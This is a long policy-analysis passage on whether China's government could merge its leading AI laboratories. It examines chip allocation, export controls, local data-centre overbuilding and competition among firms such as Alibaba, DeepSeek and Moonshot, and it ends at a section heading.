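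In November, Nvidia assumed in its fourth-quarter forecast that it would earn nothing from data-centre computing sales in China, according to a later Global Times article. American export controls and Chinese reluctance to buy could each explain this, so the forecast is poor evidence of how strict Beijing's own rules are.

Approving H200 purchases helps laboratories train better models now, but it works against the policy of steering buyers to domestic chips, which helps Chinese chipmakers catch up later. That policy also spreads China's compute over products from Huawei, Moore Threads, Cambricon and others, which would make a merged cluster harder to build.

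### Licences for models and exports

A company needs the cyberspace regulator's permission to offer a generative AI service to the public. Beijing had rules for recommendation algorithms by 2022 and has since added rules on synthetic voices and faces, generative AI and the labelling of AI-made content. Sheehan, cited in Mint, has noted that the regulator's tests at first delayed some models and drove some companies away from generative AI. The rules apply to each company separately and don't require companies to work together.

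The main new measure of 2026 concerns exports. In July Li (2026), in *US-China AI rivalry, part 2*, described Beijing weighing controls on model weights, training data and chip designs. In October the commerce and science ministries published a draft that covers 23 AI technologies. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, lists the thresholds at which a model would fall under it:

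- at least 2 trillion parameters;
- at least 10^26 arithmetic operations in training;
- a place among the world's top ten on relevant rankings.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's largest Qwen model are big enough to be covered by the draft export rules, according to The Straits Times. Companies could still sell access to their models over the internet. The draft excludes technology already in the public domain, and other open-source exports could get automatic licences. The consultation ran until 15 November.

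Export licensing lets officials learn what a laboratory has built and stop it from sending the weights abroad, but it doesn't give those weights to a Chinese rival. The controls could still help a government merge laboratories into a single national one, because it would first want to stop its best models from leaving the country.

Beijing has not settled its position on open weights. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that Xi has encouraged open source without conditions, while the planning ministry has tied it to compliance systems and the standards body is drafting rules for how companies release and reuse open models. If a single authority directed the industry, it would probably have resolved these differences by now.

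### Meetings with founders

Xi visited a technology park outside Beijing in February 2026 and told entrepreneurs, researchers and officials that China must make full use of its ability to concentrate resources on major undertakings. People who expect a merger can fairly quote this, but he has used the phrase for years about many technologies. According to Enikos.gr, which relays a New York Times article, he was looking at robot hands threading a needle during the visit, and the article is mainly about AI in factories, hospitals and schools.

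In October Ding discussed AI with the advisory board of Tsinghua University's business school. UDN's *庫克擔任主席 丁薛祥、王岐山會見北京清華經管顧委會代表* (2026) reports that Ma Huateng and Li Yanhong, the founders of Tencent and Baidu, attended the board's annual meeting. In Xinhua's *丁薛祥会见清华大学经济管理学院顾问委员会委员代表* (2026), Ding says that AI should be developed, used and governed well, and invites the advisers to support a new international AI organisation based in Shanghai. Apple's Tim Cook led the delegation, so Ding was unlikely to give Chinese companies secret instructions there. The talks that officials held with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about foreign access to their models were more substantial, because the outcome could harm those companies.

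### Foreign deals and the Manus case

Beijing has been most forceful about who may own Chinese AI companies. Jawa Pos reported that in April 2026 China's main economic authority began requiring strategic AI companies to get approval before accepting American investment. The rule lets officials block that investment while the cost of training is pushing laboratories to raise far more money.

Beijing blocked the American company Meta from buying Manus, which makes AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user. The deal had apparently at least partly gone through, since Peng writes of a "split". By October 2026 Manus was independent again. It raised more than $500 million, began reopening its Beijing office and hired heavily to compete with OpenAI and Meta in personal assistants.

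Beijing was able to pull Manus out of one of the world's richest companies, so it could presumably have told the start-up to join DeepSeek or Alibaba. Manus was unusually vulnerable because it needed new owners, but it stayed independent and added one more competitor to the Chinese market. The case is good evidence that Beijing is willing to override private owners, and some evidence that it does not use such opportunities to combine companies. However, Manus builds products on top of models, so its independence matters less to a forecast about AGI than DeepSeek's or Alibaba's would.

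The return to Beijing also helps the case for a merger in one way. Staff in Beijing are easier for the government to direct than staff abroad, and the travel limits on AI researchers can apply to them.

### How far each tool goes

The table places these measures on the four-level scale: information exchange, chip allocation, joint training projects and full merger. Some do not reach the first level.

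| Tool | How it acts on companies | Degree of coordination |
|---|---|---|
| Central Science and Technology Commission | Encourages in public, could command | None publicly known |
| AI+ guideline and 15th Five-Year Plan | Encourage | Below the first degree |
| National funds | Fund | Exchange of information, through the state's vote at DeepSeek |
| Approval of H200 purchases | Licenses | Allocation of chips |
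| Preference for domestic chips | Commands state-linked data centres, funds and encourages others | Partial allocation of chips |
| Model registration and draft export controls | License | Exchange of information with officials |
| Meetings with founders | Encourage | Exchange of information |
| Approval of foreign deals | Licenses | Below the first degree |
| Robotics consortium | Commands state firms, encourages private ones | Joint projects, but not on frontier models |
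| National Data Group | Supplies data on terms not yet public | Exchange of information at most |

Allocation of chips is the highest degree that any of these tools reaches for the companies that build frontier models.

### RAND's assessment, and what has changed

In a June 2025 assessment of these policies, RAND expected state support for research, talent, subsidised compute and applications to speed up China's progress. In a newsletter the following month, it named domestic chips, energy and talent as the areas where the state could help most. It judged the allocation of AI chips to companies inefficient and thought some of Beijing's priorities conflicted, because scarce chips forced a choice between better models now and protection from sanctions later. Overall, it forecast that China would remain at least a close second to the United States.

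That forecast has held up. According to Stanford's 2026 AI Index, as quoted by Mint, the gap in model performance had "effectively closed", and in July 2026 the Washington research institute CSIS put Chinese models months behind American ones.

It is harder to tell whether Beijing now wastes fewer chips. The consultancy Rosa & Roubini (2026) reports that the government has tightened approvals, set minimum levels of use and considered a state-run cloud to pool capacity. Central control has clearly grown, but it can also misallocate chips. If the leaked figures on Huawei chips are right, officials gave DeepSeek about 2% of the total, far less than they would have if they were trying to reach AGI first. That share makes sense if they want AI in every industry, and Chan, the RAND study's lead author, still maintained in April 2026 that they do.

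Wang cites a count of roughly 80,000 Chinese AI companies that closed or deregistered in two years. She thinks this waste is less a sign that the market is about to correct itself than a result of industrial policy, since Beijing financed solar panels and electric cars in much the same way. The comparison is reasonable for robots and applications but weaker for frontier models, because a failed start-up that has used up scarce training compute leaves little behind unless it has published its methods.

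RAND's broader study, *China's Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era*, finds that tighter local budgets since 2021 or 2022 have left less room for subsidies and that the Party-state is moving from direct spending towards mandates. It warns that political control over investment may lead to worse economic decisions even as it brings companies closer to state priorities. A shift towards mandates would make a merger order less unusual than it would have been five years ago. So far, though, the mandates on private AI companies concern which chips they buy, whose money they take and what they release.

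### Whether Beijing has ordered companies to share or merge

No known public report describes an order in the second half of 2026 for China's AI companies to share unreleased models, training data or chips, or to merge their laboratories. AI 2027 depicts official research sharing beginning in mid-2026 and growing into a single collective under DeepCent. On the public evidence, neither has happened.

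Public sources would not show a classified order, a Party document that only a few officials had read, or an official phoning two founders to suggest that their engineers share information.

Journalists, often citing unnamed sources, revealed much of what is known about the H200 approvals, the travel limits on researchers and the talks about foreign access to models. Employees, investors and suppliers of the leading laboratories evidently talk to reporters. An order for all the big companies to hand over their unreleased weights would affect many of the same people, so it would probably have leaked too, though a quiet request to two or three companies might not have.

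Chinese laboratories also share a good deal without being ordered to. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai, MiniMax and Moonshot release open models every few months and learn from each other's releases, so an order to share those weights would be pointless. A merger would add access to what companies keep private, such as training code, data and models still in development. Outsiders have few ways to see whether anyone is already sharing these.

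Reuters revealed the prototype from Shenzhen's secret chip-making project most of a year after it was built. That gives a rough idea of how long disclosure could take, so an order that Beijing gave in the summer of 2026 could still be secret at the end of the year.

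## Provincial and city competition in AI investment

Beijing steers AI companies, while provinces and cities compete to host them. People's Daily's *China's 31 Provinces to Advance Differentiated AI Development* (2026) counts more than 1,400 mentions of artificial intelligence in the 31 provincial plans for 2026 to 2030. Twenty-three provinces intend to build or improve computing infrastructure, 17 want to work on models and algorithms, and nine promise to support general-purpose large models. *全国500座智算中心* (赛格大道, 2026), a Chinese commentary on AI data centres, counts 119 of China's 293 prefecture-level cities that name AI as an industry to develop and 113 that name semiconductors.

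A merged national project would take the newest chips, which most of these local plans need. Anyone who forecasts a merger therefore has to explain how Beijing would make local governments accept it.

### Why local governments make the same choices

Senior Party officials appoint local leaders, so an ambitious mayor has to impress them. In 2005 the economists Hongbin Li and Li-An Zhou found that provincial leaders whose economies grew faster were more likely to be promoted and less likely to lose their posts. Zhou later compared the system to a tournament, in which officials of the same rank compete for a few higher posts. If promotion depends on growth, they all have a reason to back whichever industry looks most likely to grow.

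Other researchers doubt that economic growth matters so much for promotion. In 2012, Victor Shih, Christopher Adolph and Mingxing Liu found no evidence that it helped officials rise in the Party's top ranks. Factional ties, education and the revenue a province collected had more influence. Pierre Landry, Xiaobo Lü and Haiyan Duan found in 2018 that economic performance mattered more for promotion in counties than at higher levels. If they are right, county and city leaders have a stronger career reason to pursue AI projects than provincial leaders do. Some very small places have joined in, including Dong'e, a county in Shandong that planned a computing centre costing 1.5 billion yuan (about $220 million).

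Local governments would have financial reasons to compete even if growth did nothing for their leaders' careers. They keep half of the value-added tax and 40% of the corporate income tax from companies in their area, and lose both if a company moves away. Their once-large income from selling land-use rights has also fallen steeply since the property slump began in 2021, and an AI park could replace some of it.

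When Beijing names a priority, officials can also spend on it with less fear of criticism. After the Politburo's study session on AI in April 2025, officials in Zhejiang, Jilin and Shandong quickly held special meetings to show their support, a ritual called *biaotai* (declaring one's position), according to Lingua Sinica's *Directing AI*. Zhao (2025), in *中国人工智能政策关联性及区域差异性研究*, compared 84 local AI policies and found that every region relied mainly on supplying companies with resources.

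赛格大道 gives the most persuasive explanation of why this produces so many data centres. Beijing asks for self-reliance in computing, which is hard to measure. Local officials respond by building data centres, because they can report the cost, count the racks and cut a ribbon at the opening. They are judged on investment and petaflops (a petaflop is a quadrillion calculations per second), so they can meet every target with a data centre that nobody uses. Companies care instead about how many hours the chips run and what each answer costs.

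### Funds, vouchers and cheap electricity

Guidance funds are the largest of the local tools. Wang puts the capital committed to them over two decades at 7.7 trillion yuan ($1.1 trillion), though funds do not always raise or spend what they announce. Guidance funds became more important as other investors left. Dollar-denominated funds raised nearly 14% of Chinese venture money in 2021 but barely 1% by early 2025. In 2024, when venture fundraising fell to its lowest level in almost a decade, state-owned investors supplied 82% of the new money.

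Much of the money comes from the central government, but managers of the national funds usually leave the choice of companies to regional governments or private investors. For example, a national venture fund of 100 billion yuan works through three regional funds, for the Beijing area, the Yangtze delta and the cities around Hong Kong. Local funds have commonly required the companies they back to invest in the area. In January 2025 the State Council told governments not to set up funds just to attract companies, which suggests the practice had become common.

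The funds are supposed to invest over horizons of 15 to 20 years, but Wang finds that they usually expect results much sooner. This encourages them to back companies that can show quick progress, and probably to copy one another's choices.

Smaller subsidies help cover companies' running costs. Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, sets aside 128 million yuan a year for AI and computing. This includes 50 million yuan of computing vouchers, which pay part of a company's bill for rented computing, and 20 million yuan of vouchers for using AI models. 廉 (2026), on the National Bureau of Statistics website, adds that the city has a 3 billion yuan industry fund. Jiujiang, a much less prominent city in Jiangxi, has already invested more than half of its 2 billion yuan guidance fund, mainly in power and computing facilities, according to 张 and 徐 (2026). Technology parks often offer cheap or free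 offices as well.

Western provinces compete on electricity prices. Tao (2025) reports in *China's AI compute centers* that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia offer subsidies of up to 50% on power for large data centres that use Chinese chips.

Local government spending has helped create far more companies than can survive. The usual evidence is that roughly 80,000 AI companies closed or deregistered in two years, a figure Wang takes from Chinese financial commentators who warn of a bubble. China has only about 5,100 AI firms by the count in Lin's account of the industry, so the 80,000 must include many companies that merely called themselves AI businesses, perhaps to qualify for subsidies. Wuhan alone claimed 995 "AI enterprises" in 2023.

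Investors are less worried than the commentators. Yuan Bing, the chairman of TCL Capital, says in Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Draws More Funding in Six Months Than All of 2025* that a bubble is a sign of life in a young industry. His view is unsurprising, since he invests in such companies. But neither he nor the commentators claim that the failures are reducing the number of serious model builders to one.

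### Wuhan's two AGI programmes

Some cities also attract laboratories. In May 2021 the Institute of Automation, part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, announced a platform for general AI with Huawei and Wuhan's East Lake High-tech Development Zone. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes the project. The institute and Huawei helped develop a model called Zidong Taichu, which runs at a computing centre in the zone. The institute also opened a laboratory there in December 2021, with a planned staff of 200. Through the project, the institute can try its methods in local factories, hospitals and shops, and the city gets a research centre that can attract companies.

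The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2020 with state money, is taking a different approach to AGI. Its director, Zhu Songchun, a former professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, thinks AI should learn by acting in an environment, with little data and many tasks, instead of from huge amounts of text. In November 2022 Peking University opened an institute in the same Wuhan zone, with Zhu as chief scientist. The Wuhan institute is building a "social simulator", a virtual society of millions of people, to help officials predict the effects of policies and monitor large cities.

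Hannas and colleagues see Wuhan as a test for the whole country and as evidence that China is racing towards AGI by routes that foreigners overlook. They may be right about the ambition. But they also describe the two groups there as the country's largest state-funded groups working on AGI, and the state has let each pursue its own methods in the same district. The two appeared together at a forum in October 2024, but that does not mean they work under one command. If Beijing wanted a single AGI laboratory, it could merge these two much more easily than DeepSeek and Alibaba, because they have no private owners to object.

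Wuhan's AI computing centre is not close to having the compute for a frontier model. It had 400 petaflops in September 2024. An Nvidia H100 delivers about one petaflop at 16-bit precision, which Chinese figures for AI computing normally use, so the centre was roughly equal to 400 H100s.

Hannas and colleagues expected the city as a whole to reach 30,000 petaflops in 2025, which they called the highest concentration of any Chinese city. Hohhot now claims more than 125,000. The city of Beijing had 82,000 petaflops in July 2026 and aimed for more than 130,000 by the end of the year, according to *China, long seen as the world's factory* (Deng, 2026). Cities set such targets partly to outdo one another. In 2024 Guizhou's government promised 200,000 AI chips and a place among China's regions with the most computing power, China Electronics News (2024) reported, while Anhui, Shandong, Tianjin and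 Sichuan also announced expansions.

### Hundreds of data centres, many of them idle

The central government started the building boom in 2022 with "East Data, West Computing", a plan to put data centres in western provinces, where energy is cheap, to serve customers in the east. After ChatGPT came out, AI chips became the most attractive equipment to install in them. A Reuters review of government procurement documents, published in Malay Mail (2025), found that state investment in these centres rose from 2.4 billion yuan in 2023 to 24.7 billion in 2024. Over the same two years, local governments, state-backed firms and property speculators launched more than 500 AI data centres. About 150 of them had opened when EMARKETER published *From boom to bust*. By June 2026 China had more than 500 in use and nearly 400 more planned or under construction.

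New projects are still appearing in unlikely places. In July 2026, Shatian, a small coastal town in Guangdong, announced a plan to spend 100 billion yuan on a computing park on a barren island. Jiashan, a county near Shanghai, has opened the first phase of a 5 billion yuan centre with 15,000 petaflops of computing power, about as much as 15,000 H100 chips. *Backlash vs boom* (Chen, 2026) reports that towns and counties are now winning new investments ahead of some large cities.

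Local governments still spend much less than the platform companies. ByteDance alone planned to invest at least 300 billion yuan in 2026, about twelve times the spending Reuters found in state procurement documents for 2024. Reuters probably missed a good deal of local spending, but the companies have almost certainly bought most of China's best chips.

Warnings that the new centres would be empty began early. In October 2024 experts quoted in The Star's *Tech war* (2024) already expected a glut. Estimates of how much of the capacity is in use vary widely, mainly because they measure different things:

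| Who made the estimate | What it measures | Share in use |
|---|---|---|
| State Information Center, reported in 2024 | Ordinary processors in privately held servers | Under 5% |
| MIT Technology Review, cited by EMARKETER | Newly built AI computing capacity | As little as 20% |
| Four unnamed sources, Reuters, July 2025 | Data centres built in the local boom | 20% to 30% |
| Research institute of the server maker Inspur, 2026 | AI computing centres | About 30% |
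| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), for 2025 | Hours of AI chip time | 36.8% |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, June 2026 | Racks in all computing facilities | 71.4% |

The first figure has little to do with AI. The last, 71%, is the government's preferred number. Global Times' *China unfolds AI landscape with diversified local strengths* calls it the overall utilisation rate, but a Party journal describes it as the share of racks that are occupied. A customer can rent a rack and leave its machines idle, so 71% of racks could be occupied while the chips worked less than half the time.

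CAICT, which belongs to the same ministry, counted 3.8 billion chip-hours available in 2025 and 1.4 billion used. This is the most useful estimate because it measures work done. Inspur's lower figure is also credible, since the company sells servers and has no obvious reason to exaggerate how many are idle. About a third of the capacity of China's AI centres is probably in use, though use varies widely. Alibaba's chief executive says that almost none of its cloud chips are idle, but at one industrial park in the west, less than 20% of the racks were filled in a new hall for 100,000 Chinese chips.

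Many idle centres have the wrong equipment. The Korea Times' *Why Xi's warning against a 'blind' tech rush is suddenly ringing louder* (2026) reports that the Party journal Study Times complained in November 2026 that local state companies had bought low- and mid-range chips that could not keep up with new models. Others have the right chips but arrange them badly. Zheng Zheng, who manages a Shanghai computing company, describes in Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* (2026) chips grouped wrongly for the customer's job, chips that sit idle outside peak hours, and places with cheap power but no customers.

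Some data center owners never meant to sell much computing. Tom's Hardware's *China's AI data center boom goes bust* reports that companies used AI projects to obtain subsidised land, energy, loans and tax breaks, and that some sold the cheap electricity back to the grid at a profit. A project manager told Reuters that other owners assumed government offices and state firms would be their customers.

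The idle chips are therefore a poor reserve for a national AGI project, because frontier developers have already declined to rent many of them. The central government would gain more from acquiring chips that local governments and companies have not bought yet.

### Xi's question and the curbs that followed

Xi raised the problem himself at a meeting on urban policy in Beijing on 14 and 15 July 2025. According to the People's Daily, he said that local officials' new projects were always in the same few areas: artificial intelligence, computing power and new-energy vehicles. Bloomberg Law's *Xi Questions Local Officials on EV, AI Plans in Rare Rebuke* (2025) translates his question as "Should every province in the country be developing industries in these areas?" Analysts cited by Chinascope pointed out that local governments had been responding to calls from the central government.

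The planning commission had already started a national review of data centres early in 2025. It examined projects planned after 20 March more strictly and banned local governments from taking part in small ones. A person familiar with the rules told Reuters that new centres would need a signed customer and a minimum level of use. Local governments were also losing confidence, cancelling more than 100 projects in the eighteen months to July 2025, compared with 11 in 2023.

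A year after Xi's question, though, 23 provinces still planned to improve their computing infrastructure, and a planning official was still warning them against "blind expansion". Beijing was partly responsible, because it also wanted more computing. In July 2026 the commission cited estimates that computing networks would receive 4 trillion yuan in new investment by 2030, while asking that projects match demand. In May, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang had called for "orderly development" and for bringing scattered resources together, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier calls for accelerating national integrated computing network* (2026).

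Xi has since shown that he favours local projects suited to their region. On 16 October 2026 he visited Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia that is cold, windy and close to Beijing. By the end of June, Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and others had brought 89 data centre projects there, worth more than 500 billion yuan. Lianhe Zaobao's *习近平考察中国AI算力重镇乌兰察布* (2026) reports that he praised the industry's prospects but told every region to rely on its own strengths. It also reports that he asked officials to take a "correct view" of political achievement, which was a direct criticism of the career incentive.

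Ulanqab may also be the nearest thing China has to a Centralized Development Zone. Its operating and planned data centres total 12.5 gigawatts, more than three times what the fictional zone at Tianwan draws in August 2027, but only about 1.2 gigawatts was running in 2025. Rival companies have placed their chips close together in the city, but in separate buildings, and each company still controls its own.

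In November the authorities announced an investigation of Chen Jining, Shanghai's Party secretary and a member of the Politburo, who was known for supporting technology companies. The next day the Study Times article appeared and several chip companies' shares fell by about a fifth in Hong Kong. The announcement mentioned suspected violations of discipline and law but no companies, so there is no good reason yet to connect the case with AI. Whatever its cause, the investigation has probably made other local leaders more cautious about conspicuous projects.

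### Electric cars and solar panels

The same kind of competition made China the leading producer of solar panels and electric cars, but it also wasted a lot of money. Wuxi helped start Suntech, once the world's largest maker of solar panels, whose main Chinese subsidiary went bankrupt in 2013. Other cities kept backing their own manufacturers, and by 2022 the International Energy Agency put China's share of every stage of panel production above 80%. Electric cars went through a similar shake-out. Hefei's state investors put 7 billion yuan into the car maker NIO in 2020, when it was close to running out of money, and it survived.

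Hefei has since had a second success with ChangXin Memory, a chipmaker that the city's funds helped establish. It went public in July 2026 and became the most valuable company on China's domestic stock markets. A planner in Beijing might not have chosen either company. This is the best argument for letting cities make risky investments, and it suggests that a national project would lose something by ending them. Arenal, Armuña and colleagues (2025), in *Innovation Ecosystems Theory Revisited*, also concluded from expert interviews that competition between regional clusters for talent and capital was helping Chinese AI, mostly in consumer products. Their interviews predate ChatGPT, so they are weak evidence about frontier models.

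The comparison with cars is weaker for data centres. Manufacturers that made too many solar panels learned to make them more cheaply, and their customers got cheap panels. But the owner of an empty data centre learns very little from it, and the chips lose most of their value within a few years.

Some of the benefit may go to Chinese chipmakers instead, since Beijing steers state-linked data centres towards their products. Tao reports that new guidelines require data centres with government support to replace foreign chips in projects under way. The income can help Huawei and its competitors improve their next chips, but they would learn more if their current chips were running demanding work.

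### What a national zone would take from the provinces

In AI 2027, more than 80% of China's new AI chips go to the zone at Tianwan from mid-2026. A local government with a half-built data centre would then have a building, a power connection and a loan, but few chips. Nearly 400 local data centre projects are planned or under construction. Local state-owned financing companies, many already heavily in debt, carry much of the cost. Official figures for hidden local debt fell from 14.3 trillion yuan at the end of 2023 to 6.5 trillion two years later, largely because Beijing let local governments replace it with official bonds, which they still have to repay.

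The cities that host the leading laboratories would lose less than this suggests if the merged companies kept their internet businesses, as they seem to in the story. Hangzhou would still collect taxes from Alibaba's e-commerce business, but it would lose DeepSeek's researchers, the start-ups they might have founded, and the prestige that helps the city recruit other researchers. Jiangsu, which has the Tianwan plant, would gain, and other provinces would probably lobby to host the zone or parts of it.

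Local leaders could hardly refuse a direct order from Xi, since the Party can remove any of them, but they could make it slow and expensive to carry out. They approve land use and construction, and their state companies own many of the data centres. They could ask a high price for their funds' shares in AI start-ups. They could also keep ordering chips for projects they described as hospitals, factories or smart cities.

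The central government has overcome local resistance before. In 1994 it took more of the country's taxes, which raised its share of government revenue from 22% to about 56% in one year. But Vice Premier Zhu Rongji first spent months negotiating with the provinces and promised that each would keep roughly what it had collected in 1993. Local governments then collected as much tax as they could in the last months of 1993 to raise the amount they were guaranteed.

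In 2004 Beijing stopped Tieben, a private steelworks project in Jiangsu, and punished several local officials who had split it into smaller pieces to avoid central approval. This intervention was quicker but concerned only one project. The closest recent case is the rule on Chinese chips, which lets Beijing make local governments discard equipment they have already paid for.

These precedents suggest that Beijing could impose a national project on the provinces if it compensated them and accepted some evasion. Merging the laboratories would be easier than collecting the chips, because the leading model builders are mainly in Beijing, Hangzhou and Shenzhen. Many more places hope for new computing centres, and a zone that took 80% of new chips would disappoint nearly all of them.

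## Rivalry among Chinese AI firms

If Beijing decided to merge its leading AI laboratories, six companies would matter most: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. They compete for customers, researchers, investors and chips. But they are less separate than their price wars suggest, because some own shares in one another and most publish strong models that rivals can study.

### The six companies

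The table describes the companies in November and early December 2026. ByteDance and DeepSeek publish little about their finances, and much of the information on chips comes from leaks and unnamed sources.

| Company | Owners | Funding | Latest main model | Main business | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Stock-market investors in New York and Hong Kong | Online shopping profits; HK$80 billion share sale in August | Qwen4-Max | Shopping and cloud computing | Nvidia, plus its own T-Head chips |
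| ByteDance | Founder, staff and investors, many of them foreign | Advertising profits | Doubao 2.1 series | Advertising, a chatbot and workplace tools | Nvidia, partly rented abroad |
| Tencent | Stock-market investors; the Dutch company Prosus is the largest | Profits from games and advertising | Hy4 | Games, advertising and cloud computing | Nvidia, with Chinese chips for serving customers |
| DeepSeek | Founder Liang Wenfeng, 67.4% | About 156 billion yuan ($23 billion) in two rounds, including some 20 billion from Liang | V4 family | Cheap access to its models | Nvidia and a ration of Huawei chips (both reported) |
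| Moonshot | Founder and private investors, including Alibaba and Tencent | Private rounds, the last at a valuation of about $50 billion | Kimi K3 | Chatbot and paid access to its models | Rented Nvidia servers |
| Z.ai | Stock-market investors in Hong Kong | Share sales of about $4 billion in July and $5 billion in September, the second partly in convertible bonds | GLM-5.3 | Models and agents for businesses | Rented capacity; on the US trade blacklist since January 2025 |

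饶 (2026), in *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*, reports that Alibaba released Qwen4-Max in September, but The Straits Times' *Alibaba tops revenue estimates on AI cloud growth* reports that Alibaba described Qwen 4 as still in training that month. Both could be right if Alibaba released one model in the series while it trained larger ones. When Tencent released Hy4, it was the top Chinese model on Agent Arena, a ranking of AI agents, according to DoNews' *腾讯Q3营收同比增长8%，加速推进AI化变革* (2026).

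The platforms can afford to lose money on AI for years. Alibaba's AI laboratory and apps lost 10.5 billion yuan in the September quarter on revenue of 4.4 billion, while its cloud business made 8.8 billion. The start-ups have no older business to cover their losses, but their sales are growing quickly. Moonshot's annual recurring revenue (a month's subscriptions and similar income multiplied by twelve) reached $1 billion in August, and the company aims for $2 billion by the end of the year, according to wallstreet-online's *50 Milliarden*. Z.ai reached $1 billion in July, according to 孙's *智谱股价大跌28.49%，市值蒸发1775亿* (2026). In 2025 it lost 4.7 billion yuan on revenue of 724 million.

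All six want Nvidia's chips, but the platforms can order far more of them. The Standard's *China's Moonshot AI rents Nvidia advanced chips in 432m yuan contracts* cites a report that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have together ordered over 3 million of Nvidia's new RTX PRO 5500 cards, at a total list price above $35 billion. In August Moonshot signed contracts to rent 32 servers with B300 processors, which Nvidia is barred from selling to China. Such servers usually hold eight chips, so the deal probably covered about 256. The contracts valued each server at 13.5 million yuan ($2 million), roughly 350% above the American price.

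Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed on X that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had all developed their latest models on Blackwell chips, the Nvidia generation that includes the B300. His claim is unconfirmed. If it is true, a merged laboratory would need chips that some of its members have reasons not to declare, as well as chips in foreign data centres.

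### Spending on data centres

Tencent's capital expenditure was 81.4 billion yuan ($12 billion) in the September quarter, more than in all of 2025, according to The Business Times' *Tencent Q3 revenue growth slows, cloud unit benefits from AI demand*. This also exceeded the entire national AI fund. Alibaba spent 50.5 billion yuan in the same quarter and 67.8 billion in the one before. ByteDance plans to spend at least 300 billion yuan for the year, which implies a similar pace.

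This spending has exceeded the cash the businesses bring in. After investment, Alibaba had a cash outflow of 34.5 billion yuan in the quarter, and Tencent had one of 69.1 billion. The Standard's *Tencent Q3 adjusted profit down 5.7pc* (2026) attributes Tencent's outflow to large advance payments for computing. Without them, the company would have had 16.9 billion yuan left over.

Tencent expects its spending to stay near the current high level through 2027 and fall in 2028, while Alibaba expects its heaviest investment in 2027 and the first half of 2028. In September Alibaba announced plans for more than 20 gigawatts of data centres worldwide by 2032, five times what the fictional zone at Tianwan draws in August 2027. Two months later its chief executive, Wu Yongming, said that changes in countries' rules on computing might lead the company to lower its long-term target.

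These plans make a merger expensive for Beijing. Private companies are paying for most of China's AI compute because they expect to sell it or use it in their own products. If most new chips went to a national laboratory, the platforms would have little reason to keep buying at this rate, and the state would have to fund the purchases itself or force the platforms to continue. The platforms also have customers waiting. Alibaba's cloud revenue grew 53% over the year, with demand from carmakers, banks and biotechnology companies as well as AI laboratories.

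### Prices

In May 2024 ByteDance cut the price of its Doubao model by 99%, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed within days. Lin says the price cuts destroyed the profits of mid-sized companies. In May 2026 DeepSeek made a 75% cut in the price of its V4-Pro model permanent. Semafor describes Alibaba and Tencent trying to get away from the contest for market share by building their models into workplace tools, but warns that a price war could reduce their margins there too.

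Open weights make it hard to keep prices up, because any cloud provider with enough chips can run a released model and charge less than its developer, who still has to recover the cost of training. Dina (2026) notes in *Moonshot chases $50bn valuation with a double raise* that open-weight AI was losing money even as investors competed to fund Moonshot.

Prices have risen as well as fallen. Z.ai raised its developer prices by about 83% in the first quarter of 2026, and developers' use of its models still grew by about 400%. Its overseas subscriptions cost nearly as much as Anthropic's. The most likely explanation is that a good enough model can sell at a higher price, particularly when there are too few chips to serve everyone. Yicai Global's *Z.AI Rises After Chinese Firm Narrows First-Half Loss* (2026) reports that Z.ai's revenue from its developer platform rose more than 27-fold in the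 first half of the year.

A merged company could end the price war and probably recover more of its costs, which might appeal to investors and to officials who dislike destructive competition. But low prices help spread AI through the economy, as the AI+ guideline requires. As long as spreading AI is the priority, Beijing has a reason to let the companies keep undercutting each other.

### Researchers and new rivals

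The companies also compete for a small group of experienced researchers. Lin points out that China's whole frontier industry lies within a two-hour flight, so people can change employers easily. ByteDance, Tencent and others have offered millions to recruit rivals' staff. DeepSeek wants to at least double the size of every department, according to Semafor, and it will probably have to hire many of the new people from competitors.

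Other researchers leave to start their own companies. Peng reports that Hu Han, a former core engineer on Tencent's models, was raising money in October 2026 at a target valuation of several hundred million dollars. A former ByteDance intern already runs a laboratory worth $200 million. Researchers who expect to do this well on the open market would have a lot to lose in a merger.

Poaching also helps new entrants. The three newcomers from other industries that The Information mentions appear to be the phone and car maker Xiaomi, the food-delivery company Meituan and the games developer miHoYo. Luo Fuli, who had worked on DeepSeek's models, joined Xiaomi in 2025 to work on that company's models. Newcomers like these can use a model in products they already sell, so they can justify building one even if they earn little from selling access to it.

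This would make it hard to decide which companies to merge. If Beijing combined only the six, unhappy researchers could move to Xiaomi or Meituan, which would become stronger rivals to the national project. Officials would have to include the newcomers, ration their chips or stop researchers from changing jobs. AI 2027 avoids the problem by moving all the best researchers into one collective.

### Stock listings

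Z.ai and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Z.ai sold its shares at HK$116.20, and the price reached HK$2,980 on 22 June. By 1 December it had fallen to HK$379.20, according to the investor article *Z.AI Aktie* (2026). Investors who bought new shares in July at HK$1,588 had by then lost about three quarters of their money. The Straits Times' *China’s next AI deals clouded by sell-off after Anthropic IPO* (2026) reports that MiniMax's shares fell below their issue price in November, during a worldwide sell-off of AI shares.

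Other companies still want to list. Moonshot plans to raise up to $5 billion in Hong Kong in the first quarter of 2027. DeepSeek is aiming for early 2027 and has reportedly hired the state-backed broker CITIC Securities to prepare a listing in Shanghai. Z.ai intends to sell shares in mainland China as well, partly to pay for its work on AGI. The video platform Kuaishou has chosen banks for a listing of its AI video business, Kling, that could raise more than $1 billion.

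Beijing would be unlikely to let the public buy shares in DeepSeek and Moonshot if it planned to merge them into another organisation within months. If the listings go ahead, that will be good evidence that the financial regulators don't know of any such plan. Delays would be weaker evidence of a planned merger. The Financial Times reported in November that the securities regulator had informally told banks to pause new listings, but falling share prices are enough to explain that.

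### Rivals that own shares in each other

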